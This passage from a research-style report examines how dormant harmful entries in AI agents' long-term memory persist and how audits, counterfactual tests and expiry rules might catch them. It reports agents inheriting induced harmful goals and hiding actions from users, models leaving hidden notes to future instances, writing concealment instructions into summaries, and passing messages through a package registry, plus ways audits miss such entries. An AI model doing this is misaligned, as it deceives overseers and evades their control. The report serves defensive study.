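These were the three most harmful goals in the test. Each unrelated session gives an agent another chance to read the note and recognize it as harmful, which is easier when the note is about stealing weights than when it is about how to present results. Flagrant entries therefore seem less likely to last than subtle ones, although three cases are too few to establish this. The payment-hold entry is more like the notes that lasted, because it gives a sensible-sounding reason.

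One hundred sessions may also cover only a short period. A purchasing agent that starts five sessions a day would run 100 sessions in 20 working days, while the trigger situation in the earlier example came up only about once in 20 weeks.

The test also left out most of the ways an entry can disappear. The unrelated sessions could add notes but not delete any, and nothing merged or summarised the memory. If a memory summarises its contents, a note would have to survive every rewriting as well as every reading. Memories of this kind lost most of their facts in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

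More important, the program loaded the whole memory into every session, so the second agent always saw the note. The experiment therefore tested only entries that are in view but unused, not those that stay on disk until a search retrieves them. Entries on disk may have less effect. When the researchers took the memory tool away in one variation, agents left their goals in ordinary files, and success fell to 11% of runs, mainly because the second agent seldom opened the file.

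Age makes an entry in one of OpenClaw's older daily logs harder to retrieve. With a search weight that halves every 30 days, the payment-hold entry would fall to about 4% of its original weight after 20 weeks. A close match in wording could still bring it back, but no published experiment has tested this by following an on-demand entry through months without use.

### Acting before the opportunity arrives

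An entry that lasts for 100 sessions is dangerous mainly if it doesn't act in the meantime, and many of these did. Das and colleagues ran the second session both with and without an opportunity to carry out the goal. They removed the opportunity by, for example, withholding the permission, leaving a monitoring system on or taking the relevant occasion out of the task. The second agent attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs with the opportunity and in 32% of runs without it.

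The gap was even narrower for plainly harmful goals, at 69% against 47%. The agents had inherited a goal but often acted on it too early, and a note that prompts early attempts is no longer dormant.

The payment-hold entry would be much easier to catch if it behaved this way. Suppose one held payment a week arrives while the approver is at her desk, and the agent has a 32% chance of trying to release it anyway. The chance of four weeks without an attempt is 0.68⁴, or about 21%, so she would probably find out within a month.

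The rate of premature attempts averaged 32%, but it ranged from 0% to 85% across scenarios and only from 15% to 51% across models. In the scenarios with the highest rates, an entry would soon be exposed, while in those with the lowest it could stay hidden indefinitely. The sessions without an opportunity also tended to involve a task similar to the trigger situation, but without a needed permission or occasion. The results of Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that an entry is far less active during unrelated work. How long an entry stays hidden therefore depends on how often the agent's routine work comes close to the trigger situation without reaching it.

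In 53% of the successful runs with a stated goal, the second agent's messages to the user did not reveal the harmful action. Some of this concealment was part of the goal, as in the scenario where the agent was to delete a backup and leave the deletion out of its summary. A person who reads only the agent's replies would miss many of these actions, but the attempted tool calls would appear in a log.

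### What laboratories have seen

Das and colleagues had to induce the misalignment, but they also cite cases in which models left unrequested notes during tests or training. They say Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early version of the model left "hidden notes to future instances of itself". They also cite two September 2026 reports by OpenAI, whose models had written unauthorised instructions, including instructions to conceal mistakes, into the summaries they make when a long session has to be compressed. An August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute describes misaligned goals that persisted through such compressions during a cybersecurity test.

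Agents can also pass information between runs without a memory feature. In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI used an internal registry of software packages as a message board. Agents in separate runs left notes there, which later agents read and built on.

These cases make it more plausible that a model would write such a note without an experimenter's prompt, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use or how long the notes would keep working. Unlike the notes in the experiment, the summaries are read by the model as soon as the session continues, so an instruction in one can take effect at once. But an instruction to conceal mistakes has no effect until there is a mistake to conceal, which could be many sessions later if the agent's framework copies the summary into long-term memory.

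## Would reading the memory reveal it?

Reading the memory would sometimes reveal dormant content. The purchasing agent's memory is text, so an employee who searches it for "hold" will find the entry in seconds. She can check when the agent wrote it, read the daily logs from the same weeks and compare today's memory with last week's copy. Nobody can search a model's weights this way to find what makes it careless about payment holds. Redwood Research recommends keeping long-term memory in text because text is easier to audit.

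But she has to think of searching for holds and then see what is wrong with a sentence that includes a sensible reason, which is the harder step.

### Four kinds of audit

In a memory audit, a person or a model examines entries to find any that are harmful or have drifted. Audits differ mainly in when they happen and how much of the memory they cover.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | What it finds most easily | What it tends to miss |
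|---|---|---|---|
| Screening at writing | Each new entry, before the store accepts it | Entries that are harmful on their face | Entries that become harmful through later events or later entries |
| Audit of the whole store | Every entry, perhaps once a month | Contradictions, duplicates, outdated facts | One odd sentence among thousands |
| Version comparison | Whatever has changed since an earlier copy | Lost conditions, rewritten rules, notes that return after a clean-up | Anything the earlier copy already contained |
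| Check at retrieval | The few entries a search has returned for the current task | Entries that fit the task badly | Every dormant entry, until its trigger situation arrives |

During screening, the auditor would see the payment-hold entry by itself, but in an audit of the whole store they could compare it with "Send held payments to the approver with the invoice" and find that the two conflict.

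If the agent changes 40 entries a week, comparing versions of the memory lets the employee read 40 entries instead of 2,000. Yang and colleagues used this method in *MemoryDojo*, where they compared copies of the memory from before and after the session in which they planted an instruction. This let them distinguish the planted entries from copies the agent made later. In the manufacturer's case, however, the comparison would show only a new line in MEMORY.md. The employee would have to open the two March notes behind it to discover that the line omits the finance director's permission. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that makes this easier by linking each part of a stored procedure to the runs that support it.

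According to the survey, researchers have concentrated their defences on retrieval. An auditor at that stage can use the current situation to judge an entry, which is an advantage with dormant entries. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), for example, has a model clean the retrieved entries before the agent reads them. But a check at retrieval can't warn the manufacturer in advance, and it has to be right while a payment is waiting.

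### What users and operators can see

Someone who runs OpenClaw can open every file in the workspace. Users of commercial assistants depend on what the company displays, which can be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two users, disclosed personal details about them over many conversations and then questioned the assistants to find out what they had stored. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer of these details than the assistants had stored.

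Even after the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some of the details, including some about health. Jarin and colleagues studied personal facts, not lessons or instructions, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many decision rules are hidden. But a user who reads the whole memory page and finds nothing wrong may not have read everything that can affect the assistant.

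An auditor with full access to a memory will still overlook things if they explore it through the agent's search tool instead of reading all of it. In *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents with five different memory systems helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback. A model then tried to reconstruct each characteristic from the memory, and another model graded the result from 0 to 1. The average score was about 0.6 when the first model could read the whole store, and lower when it could read only the five items that the memory system's own search returned.

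Some of the shortfall arose because the simulated user never disclosed the characteristic. But the reader in this test knew which 31 things to look for, an advantage a safety auditor lacks. Ma and colleagues also point out that a large store can overflow the reader's context, and they treat the resulting loss as a sign that the store is hard to audit. The agents completed nearly all their tasks, but so did an agent without any memory, so task completion revealed almost nothing about what the memory contained.

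### An auditor that read every note

Das and colleagues studied harmful goals that one agent leaves for another, and tested screening each note before it entered the store. Claude Opus 4.8 read each note and classified it as benign or adversarial. The program discarded the notes it labeled adversarial, and the second agent worked with the rest.

| Type of goal | Success without the auditor | Success with the auditor | Share of successes that remained |
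|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 27% | 47% |
| Plainly harmful | 48% | 14% | 29% |
| Undesirable in context | 68% | 40% | 59% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, with the success rate falling from 71% to 34%. These come from a smaller set of 156 combinations of scenario and model, which the researchers used to compare several defences on equal terms. The success rate without the auditor was higher in this set, but the auditor again cut it by slightly more than half.

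This is a useful reduction for a check that takes little effort. The check was weakest on the undesirable goals, though, and the purchasing agent's payment-hold entry has more in common with those than with a plan to steal a model's weights. The auditor saw only the text of the note, with no information about the firm, its rules or the events behind the note. An auditor with access to the manufacturer's payment policy might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

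When Das and colleagues removed the memory tools in the same 156 combinations, the success rate was 11%, so removal prevented more than the auditor did. But the agents still wrote their goals to other files, such as handover notes, in 74% of first sessions. The effect of removing the tools varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer passed on any of the 15 goals it had passed on through memory, while Gemini 3.6 Flash still passed on all but one of its goals. An audit that covers only the official memory store can therefore miss text in a shared folder that has the same effect.

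### How many flags would be right?

An auditor can also flag harmless entries by mistake, and these far outnumber harmful ones in a real memory store. Suppose 5 of the purchasing agent's 2,000 entries are harmful, and an auditor catches half of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful entries flagged: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5
- Sound entries flagged: 1,995 × 0.02 = 39.9

The auditor raises about 42 flags, and about 6% of them are right. Most are wrong because sound entries outnumber harmful ones by 399 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on sound entries produces many false flags. If the auditor caught all 5 harmful entries but raised as many false flags, 11% of its flags would be right. Cutting the error rate on sound entries to 0.2% would help more, raising the share to 39% even if the auditor caught no more harmful entries.

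A person could check 42 flagged entries in an afternoon, so false alarms alone don't make the audit impractical for a store this size. But she has to pick out the two or three harmful ones, and the payment-hold entry may look as reasonable to her as the others. If she deletes all 42 to be safe, the agent loses about 40 useful entries, possibly including the instructions for a flooded server room. The agents in Chen and colleagues' repair test often lost harmless entries too. Either way, two or three harmful entries that the auditor never flagged stay in the store.

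A second auditor could shorten the list. If the two auditors made independent errors and the employee checked only the entries both had flagged, she would have about two to check, and 61% of the flags would be right. But this method would catch only a quarter of the harmful entries. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since two models given the same plausible sentence will probably both fail to flag it.

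Repeated audits raise a similar problem. Next month the auditor will flag most of the same sound entries again unless the employee records which ones she has cleared and limits the audit to what has changed. This saves her a lot of work, but if she clears the payment-hold entry by mistake, later audits will skip it.

### The reader doesn't have the situation in mind

The entry about payment holds does harm only in certain situations, such as when a fraudulent supplier knows when the approver is on holiday. Nothing in the entry's wording suggests such a situation, so an auditor who reads it won't think of one.

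*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases in which an attacker gets false or harmful content into an agent's memory. Some entries were harmful on their own, such as a false address for a company's software service. Others were dormant, such as an instruction to send a blind copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. In a third group of cases, several entries did harm only in combination. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

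| Planted content | No defence | Consistency check at writing | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful on its own | 45.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Harmful only in combination | 51.7 | 22.5 | 11.6 |
| Dormant until a trigger | 76.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 |

The combined defences added a filter for unusual entries and a rule that gave unreliable sources less weight at retrieval. They reduced accuracy on ordinary work only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

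Gao and colleagues found that the consistency check prevented about 64% of the harm from dormant entries, compared with 89% for entries that were harmful on their own. Their description of dormant entries as a structural blind spot for checks at writing is stronger than these figures support. Their published example, an instruction to copy financial reports to an outsider, is also easier to catch than the payment-hold entry, because a careful reader would question it without having to imagine the situation at the end of the month. The check would probably do worse on entries with no such warning sign.

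An auditor can compensate by asking when each entry would change a decision and whether the finance director would approve of that decision. This takes longer than asking whether the entry looks suspicious, and it works only if the auditor thinks of the situation in which the entry would matter.

### A bad lesson can look like a good policy

In one scenario from Das and colleagues' study, an assistant publishes a company's weekly sales report. The assistant has stored a lesson that when a single customer moves a figure by more than 25%, the headline should show a four-week average, because two such swings had caused needless alarm. Many managers would accept this as good practice. But the company defines the figure as one week's sales, and when a customer really does cut back, the average makes a missed target look as if it was met.

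An auditor can't tell from the sentence alone whether the lesson is good. They also need the company's definition of the figure, just as the manufacturer's auditor needs to know that the finance director allowed one release after checking the invoice herself. An entry is easier to judge if it links to its origins and someone follows the link.

The choice of auditor also matters. The agent is convenient because it already has access to its own memory, but Redwood Research warns that an AI system that agrees with an entry when it reads it may decide not to report it. A separate copy of the model, run without that memory, would at least start from the original weights alone. Redwood Research also suggests looking for entries that the system refers to unusually often. That could expose a note that spreads, but a dormant entry may have no record of use.

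### Comparing an entry with its neighbours

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid judging memory entries in isolation. It gives the example of the rule "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which sounds reasonable on its own but becomes harmful when a phishing message arrives. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

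A-MemGuard works at retrieval, in five steps:

1. The program retrieves several entries related to the task, usually four.
2. For each entry, the model works out what it would do if it relied on that entry.
3. The program reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of connected steps and scores how far the chain departs from the others.
4. It discards entries whose chains depart too far, and keeps the rejected reasoning in a separate store of "lessons".
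5. Before the agent acts, the program compares its plan with those lessons, and the agent revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake.

When the phishing email arrives, the rule about urgency stands out because it is the only memory that leads to reasoning in favour of the attacker's message.

According to the paper's abstract, the method cuts the success of attacks by more than 95%. That holds for retrieval, an early stage of the attack, in one test with a health-records agent, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. End-to-end success in that test fell from 100% to 6–36%, depending on the model and the search method. In a question-answering test, end-to-end success fell much less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. The method still beat a conventional model-based auditor, which left end-to-end success at 100% in three of the four health-records setups. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and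 a small Llama model, both old by late 2026.

A comparison of this kind needs several relevant entries, most of them sound. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only a small part of the memory, and *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method fails once forged entries are the majority. Wei and colleagues found that 4% of attacks succeeded from start to finish when they retrieved eight entries per task, and 42% when they retrieved two.

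Rare situations tend to leave few relevant entries. The purchasing agent retrieves five entries on the day the approver is away, but only two cover what to do about a hold. Those two conflict, so there is no majority against which the harmful entry would stand out.

When Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their own benchmark, their version skipped the check if there was only one record, because there was nothing to compare it with. A lesson from an event that happened once would often have no other record for comparison.

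### Entries that matter only together

Suppose the purchasing agent's memory contains these two notes:

- "The plant manager stands in for the approver on Fridays."
- "The plant manager is happy with any gasket invoice under €5,000."

Both memory entries may be accurate, and an auditor who read either one alone would have no reason to object. Together they could lead the agent to release a held gasket invoice on a Friday without showing it to anyone, because the person who could stop the payment seems to have agreed already.

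Screening each note as it is written is badly suited to this, because the second note may arrive months after the first. Checking every combination isn't practical either, since a store of 2,000 entries contains 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three. An auditor model could read the whole store at once, because 2,000 single sentences would fit in a current model's context. But the results on Locomo-Plus showed that models often fail to connect a remark with a later situation that calls for it, even when both are in their context. An auditor would have to make that connection without being given the situation.

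Such groups work only if the search returns all the pieces together. In Gao and colleagues' tests with checks when memories are written, the agent stored the pieces but the search failed to return them all in 39% of cases. When it did return them all, they changed the agent's response 84% of the time. Improving the search would therefore remove some of this accidental protection.

### Memory that isn't text

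All of this assumes that the memory is stored as readable text. Ordinary on-demand memory uses embeddings to find entries but also stores their text. In *latent memory*, each stored item is a set of numbers that the model takes in directly, and it need not correspond to any sentence.

A language model converts each piece of its input text into a list of numbers before it does anything else. *ElasticMem* (2026) describes how a latent memory adds further lists to that sequence:

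*X* = [*E*(*x*₁), …, *E*(*x*ₜ), *z*₁, …, *z*_B]

Here *E*(*x*₁) to *E*(*x*ₜ) are the lists for the *t* pieces of text, and *z*₁ to *z*_B are the *B* memory items. Other designs produce the items differently. *FlashMem* (2026), for example, builds them from the model's own internal states. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) covers stores of this type that persist when the context is reset and change with experience, so these stores could serve as an agent's long-term memory.

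Developers have good reasons to want latent memory, since it takes up less of the context and can preserve detail that a written summary loses. But it "remains largely opaque and difficult to interpret", according to *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026). An employee who searched such a store for "hold" would find nothing. If she compared it with last week's copy, she would see that some numbers had changed but not what the change meant.

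*NextMem* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It converts facts into a latent form designed to be turned back into the original text by a program, so an auditor could read the reconstruction. However, the reconstruction could get the fact right and still omit something in the latent form that affects the agent.

The products described earlier show users their memories as text, so for now unreadable memory is mainly a concern about future systems. Redwood Research thinks that committing to readable memory may be uncompetitive, because a developer that gives it up could build a more capable agent. Redwood also argues that even text might not reveal dormant content, since a model might easily hide a message to later sessions in sentences that look innocent to a human.

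## Would testing the agent together with its memory reveal it?

A test can find a dormant entry that a reader would pass over, because the tester doesn't have to judge whether the entry looks wrong. The tester can give the purchasing agent a held payment on a simulated day when the approver is away, and see whether it releases the money. But the agent must have its own memory during the test, and someone has to think to test that situation.

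### Why tests before deployment miss it

Developers test an agent before customers use it, when its memory is empty or contains material made up for the test. In *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, the agent starts each sequence of tasks either with no memory or with 20 randomly chosen, unrelated skills. Starting with the unrelated skills shows whether clutter interferes with retrieval. Neither starting memory could contain the payment-hold entry, because the purchasing agent wrote that entry after it had started work.

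Redwood Research argues that even a more realistic synthetic store would fall short. In a real memory, earlier entries influenced what the agent did, what it wrote down next and which notes survived. A developer could not reproduce that history, even with a synthetic store as large as the real one. Some dangerous states may also appear only after far more activity than a testing budget covers. Redwood is concerned with misaligned values that spread through memory, but its argument also applies to the payment-hold entry, which exists because one supplier left and one director made an exception. A developer inventing 2,000 entries would be unlikely to invent that one.

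However, the manufacturer doesn't need to simulate this history, because its agent's memory already contains the results. It can copy the real store at intervals and test each copy. Redwood also suggests repeating audits during deployment, but warns that this takes substantial resources and that the auditors may be busy with the next model. Zhu and colleagues tested growing memories at ten points between the 8th and 50th sessions, but they checked what the agents could recall, not how they would behave.

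Because the trigger situation is rare, a manufacturer that tests regularly will probably test a new entry before it causes harm. Suppose the manufacturer tests a copy every four weeks, or every 400 invoices, so that a new entry waits 200 invoices on average for its first test. In the earlier example, the payment-hold entry caused a release in 0.024% of tasks, so the chance that it causes one before its first test is about 5%. But a copy contains the memory as it is on one day, and the next consolidation may remove another qualifier. Redwood's argument therefore still holds against approving an agent's memory once, before deployment, and never testing it again.

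### How a counterfactual test works

In a counterfactual test, the tester runs the same task with and without an entry and compares what the agent does. For the payment-hold entry, the steps would be:

1. Copy the memory store and connect the agent to simulated email and payment systems, so that no real money moves.
2. Pick the entry.
3. Write situations in which it might matter, such as a held invoice from a familiar supplier and an automatic reply saying that the approver is on holiday until Monday.
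4. Run the agent several times with the full store and several times with the entry deleted, starting from the same saved state each time.
5. Compare the actions, in this case whether the agent released the payment.

Testing the agent with and without *e* in its memory estimates both sides of the definition of dormancy, *A*(*M*, *s*) and *A*(*M* without *e*, *s*), for a situation *s* that the agent has not yet met.

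Deleting an entry from the store lets the next-ranked one into the context. A tester deciding whether to delete the entry should allow this, because it would also happen in use. To measure the effect of the sentence alone, the tester would remove it from the context and leave everything else in place. *MemCredit* (2026), a method for estimating how useful each memory is to a web agent, makes this second comparison, starting both runs from the same saved environment with the other memories in the same order. According to the paper, the difference between the runs may still reflect the length or position of the added text as well as its content.

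The tester also has to allow for chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) checks explanations of agent failures by replacing one action in a recorded run and letting the agent continue. As a placebo, it restarts the agent at the same point with its original action, because an agent sometimes recovers without any correction. It runs each version five times and compares the success rates. In a memory test, fresh runs with the full store serve as a better placebo than an old log.

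Five runs of each version can still be too few to tell whether the entry affects the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent releases the payment in three of the five runs with the entry and in none of the five without it. If the entry made no difference, the chance that all three releases would come from the runs with the entry is one in twelve. The tester would have good reason to worry about the releases, but should do more runs before attributing them to the entry.

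Comparing actions is easier than comparing replies, because a program can often score actions. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) studied what happens when a memory loses the record of who said something. It tested seven models on 350 cases and a counterpart to each, under seven memory conditions, including one with no memory. A fixed rule scored the first action in each of the 34,300 runs. The researchers put the memory directly into the context, so the runs did not test whether a search would have found it.

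*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) instead proposes comparing the model's internal states when it processes a factual question and a hypothetical one with the same memory. This might reveal an effect of the memory that hasn't yet changed any action, but the tester needs access to those states and still has to decide whether the difference matters.

A counterfactual test can also work on latent memory, since a tester can remove a block of numbers without knowing what it means. But the tester would have no text to help them guess which situation triggers the content.

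### Scenarios written for each memory

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) automated a test of this kind for chat assistants, to decide whether a new memory should be stored. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant wrongly records that the user is strictly vegetarian. Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant refuses to suggest one.

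For each proposed memory, a model writes three requests. The memory should help with the first and make no difference to the second. The third changes something, such as the person concerned or the time, so that applying the memory could be a mistake. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory. One model then picks the better answer without being told which one used the memory, and another judges whether the memory caused the difference.

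The memory gets a score between −1.5 and +1 on each request, and ConMem stores it if the average is positive. A memory that helps with the first request (+1), has no effect on the second (0) and does harm in the third (−1.5) averages about −0.17, so ConMem rejects it. If the third request doesn't trigger the harm, the same memory averages about +0.33 and ConMem stores it.

The researchers tested this on 1,079 memories that users had already judged, 779 of them worth storing and 300 not. ConMem agreed with the users in 75.2% of cases, only slightly more than the 72.2% that storing everything would have achieved. It kept 89% of the memories that users wanted but rejected only 39% of the unwanted ones. It did worst on memories applied in the wrong context, the category closest to the payment-hold entry, rejecting just 4 of 31. MemoryBank, a simpler method that scores recency, relevance and importance,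 rejected 70% of the unwanted memories but also about a third of the wanted ones.

Most of ConMem's errors were storing unwanted memories. These memories scored an average of +0.85 on the first request and +0.11 on the third, so the scenario meant to expose the harm usually didn't. Agreement fell to 55% when the researchers removed the judgement about cause, which shows how easily a tester can mistake ordinary variation between two answers for an effect of memory.

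The test compared chat replies, not actions, and the users had judged whether they wanted a memory, not whether it was dangerous. It also gave the assistant one memory at a time, without the rest of the store. The results therefore don't show how often a similar test would catch the payment-hold entry, but they show that three scenarios written for a memory may not include the right one.

### Comparing harmful memory with harmless memory

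An agent might behave differently only because it has more text in its context. To rule this out, *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions: no added memory, a harmless memory, and a harmful one that told the agent to use a particular tool or to change the order of its steps. Each test session started with an empty chat history, so earlier conversation could not explain a change in behavior. The researchers then checked the record of tool calls against a safety policy.

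In tests of three models and two software frameworks, no agent broke the policy when it had no added memory or a harmless one. With a harmful memory, agents chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials and broke a required order of steps in 53% to 69%. These figures are easy to interpret because the agents didn't break the policy by themselves or in response to just any memory.

The manufacturer could use the same comparison, but testing only routine invoices would not be enough. The harmful rules in this experiment applied to ordinary tasks, so they were not dormant.

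### Verdicts on entries in use

Instead of staging situations, an operator can have each entry judged as the agent works. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, built such a system for programmers who use coding agents. Before each turn, the programmer sees which memories the system will load and can change the selection. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reads the full exchange and gives each loaded memory one of four verdicts:

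| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Violated | The agent did not follow the memory |
| Shaped | The memory changed what the agent did |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn required it |
| No visible effect | The audit saw no sign that it changed anything |

The separate branch doesn't rely on the agent's account, because an agent may claim to follow a rule while breaking it. In one example, the agent sends a payment service the amount 12.5, although a memory requires prices in whole cents. The audit marks that memory as violated and identifies the line of output that broke it.

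In a study with 132 participants, those who used MemoSync were better at judging which memories the agent had applied. Their ratings on a five-point scale differed from those of a model that examined the finished code by an average of 0.19 points, compared with 0.42 for participants whose agent managed its memory automatically and 0.38 for those who kept it in plain files. In a separate week-long trial, one developer left the agent working and later found that the audit had flagged a broken rule they would otherwise have missed.

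But the audit examines one run and doesn't repeat it without the memory, so a verdict of "shaped" is an opinion about cause. The audit also covers only loaded memories. On an ordinary day, the agent wouldn't load the payment-hold entry, so the entry would receive no verdict. If the agent did load it, the verdict would be "not applicable".

*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) uses a stricter scheme for similar labels. It assesses an entry's effect only if the agent acted on the entry, and it requires positive evidence before recording "no effect". Otherwise the effect remains undetermined. This is safer, although even a well-supported "no effect" applies only to the task that was run.

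A log of what the agent retrieved gives even less information. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) points out that frequent retrieval doesn't show that a memory helps. It offers a way to check in advance whether a given log can determine this. The log contains no information about an entry that no search has returned yet.

### Tracing harm back to an entry

Once an agent has done something harmful, an investigator can use the same kind of comparison to find the entry responsible. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, also called *MemAudit* but unrelated to the benchmark by Ma and colleagues. It starts from a harmful event, consisting of the task, what the agent did and the memories it had retrieved. The program removes one of those memories, replays the task and calculates

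influence of *e* = harm in the original run − harm in the replay without *e*

In the experiments, harm was either 1 or 0, so a memory scored 1 if removing it prevented the harm. The program combines this score with a second one, which is higher for memories that contradict others on similar topics. It then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

The researchers tested the method on two attacks. In one, planted memories made an agent give the wrong letter for multiple-choice questions that contained the word "food". In the other, planted memories made a shopping agent buy a particular product whenever a customer wanted a toothbrush. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

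| Task and model | Before the audit | After, using replay alone | After, using both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 45.6 | 0.0 |

Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference, so the method was finding the harmful ones. But the zero success rates depended on the weight given to each score. The best results came with 60% of the weight on replay. With 40% or 80% on replay, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers also measured success on the same tasks they had used to find the harmful memories, so results on new tasks might be worse.

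The method stopped working when planted memories made up about a quarter of the store. At that level, 40% to 70% of attacks in the question test succeeded after the audit, because removing one planted memory left others that supported the same answer.

The method's main limit for dormant content is that someone must already have noticed the harm. Until the purchasing agent releases a payment, there is no event to replay. After the first release, the method could be very useful, since the investigator would have only five retrieved entries to check. The investigator needs a log of those entries or must repeat the search to identify them. If consolidation has rewritten the memory since the payment, a repeated search may return different entries, so the manufacturer would need a copy of the store from the day of the payment.

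### What testing would cost the manufacturer

If each run has probability *p* of revealing the problem, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The payment-hold entry takes effect in 0.024% of randomly chosen tasks, so finding it that way would take about 12,500 runs. At 100 invoices a week, the agent would need about two years and five months to handle that many. In a situation written to trigger the entry, it takes effect 48% of the time, so five runs are enough to find it.

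| Test | Runs |
|---|---|
| Random tasks | 12,500 |
| Situations written for the payment-hold entry | 5 |
| Situations written for each of the 2,000 entries | 10,000 |
| Situations written for 50 selected entries | 250 |

These totals count only runs with the full memory store. Runs with an entry removed would add little to them, because the tester needs those runs only after seeing a decision that the finance director would reject.

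Testing every entry separately saves little here, because random tasks test all the entries at once. It saves more when the trigger situation is rarer. If held payments and absences coincided once in 20,000 tasks, random testing would take about 125,000 runs, while testing with the written situations would still take 10,000.

The largest reduction in runs comes from testing only selected entries. The manufacturer could choose entries that mention payments, permissions or outsiders, or those flagged by a reading audit. Testing the 42 or so entries that the auditor flagged in the earlier example would take about 210 runs and could show which of them lead to a bad decision. This would not find harmful entries that the auditor missed.

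Five runs per entry are also enough only if the agent follows the entry in at least about half of its trigger situations. If the agent follows it in only 10% of them, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it. The tester would then need 29 runs per entry, or 58,000 for the whole store.

### When the test would mislead

Five runs are enough only if the tester can guess the trigger situation. This is easy for the payment-hold entry, whose wording describes it. It is harder for "The haulage contractor is in effect part of the company", which doesn't mention price lists, or for the memories about private life that changed professional tasks in the study by Dabas and colleagues. If only one in four of the situations the tester writes is a real trigger, the chance of seeing the problem falls to 12% per run, and the tester needs 24 runs, each with a different situation. A model can write these situations,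 and Redwood Research suggests asking the AI system itself to look for ones that would reveal a problem. ConMem's results suggest that such situations often miss the real trigger.

The calculation also treats each entry as acting alone, but duplicates can hide each other's effect. *MeClear* (2026) proves that this happens no matter how many entries support the same harm, as long as any one of them is enough to cause it. It proposes dividing the blame by considering every order in which the entries could be added to the context. The harm appears when the first of the *r* redundant entries is added, and each is equally likely to be first, so each receives 1/*r* of the blame, or half if there are two copies of the lesson about holds.

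Duplicates mainly make it harder to tell which entry is responsible. The tester would still see the problem, because the agent would release the payment in the runs with the full store. To find the cause, the tester can also test each entry alone. *ReplayLens* (2026) mentions a method called CAMEO that compares an entry's effect alone with its effect inside the whole memory. A single copy of the lesson would trigger the release when tested alone. Neither of the two notes about the plant manager would, because both are needed, but deleting either one from the full store would prevent the release.

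Testing pairs directly is more thorough but takes many more runs. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) tests which facts the safety of a planned action depends on by changing one fact at a time, and then changing pairs of facts that made no difference individually. With five runs per pair, testing all the pairs among 50 selected entries would take 6,125 runs, and testing all the pairs in the purchasing agent's store would take about ten million.

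An agent may also behave differently in a test than at work. In one of Leong's experiments, a simulated tool returned the message "Task complete", and the model stopped before it sent the confidential document. This looked exactly like safe behaviour until he found the cause. If the manufacturer's simulated payment system responds slightly differently from the real one, it could hide a release in the same way. A model that recognizes the simulation as a test might also be more careful than usual.

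A test result applies to only one combination of memory and model, so the manufacturer should repeat the test when it changes the model. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of a question with two equally likely answers. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, even if the right answer is in its memory. A capable model is also wrong half the time when its memory is empty, but it is always right when the memory contains the answer. The memory seems useless until a better model reads it, and a harmful entry could likewise seem to have no effect until the manufacturer upgrades the model.

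The same paper shows that replaying fixed tasks can hide the consequences of an agent's own actions. Two agents can make equally many errors in a replay, yet in live use one can make none while the other is wrong three-quarters of the time, because each agent's early actions affect which tasks it gets later. For example, if the purchasing agent released one held payment during the approver's holiday, a dishonest supplier might notice and send the next doubtful invoice when she was away again. The trigger situation would then come up more often than in any test set drawn from last year's invoices.

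## What keeps dormant content in check, and at what cost?

Someone reading the memory has to recognize a harmful entry to catch it, and a tester has to think of the situation that triggers it. Other measures limit what an entry can do even if nobody finds it. Most of these affect good and bad entries alike, so their main drawback is that they also remove or block useful content.

### Expiry and resets

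The simplest measure is to delete entries after a set time, such as 90 days. Suppose the purchasing agent's memory also holds a lesson from an attempted fraud: "If a supplier emails new bank details, phone the number in the contract before paying." Such an email arrives about once a year, so this lesson is as dormant as the payment-hold entry, but the manufacturer badly wants to keep it.

The result depends on when the 90 days start:

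| Rule | Payment-hold entry | Lesson about bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 90 days after writing | Disappears, with a 27% chance of causing a release first | Disappears, with a 78% chance that no such email has arrived yet |
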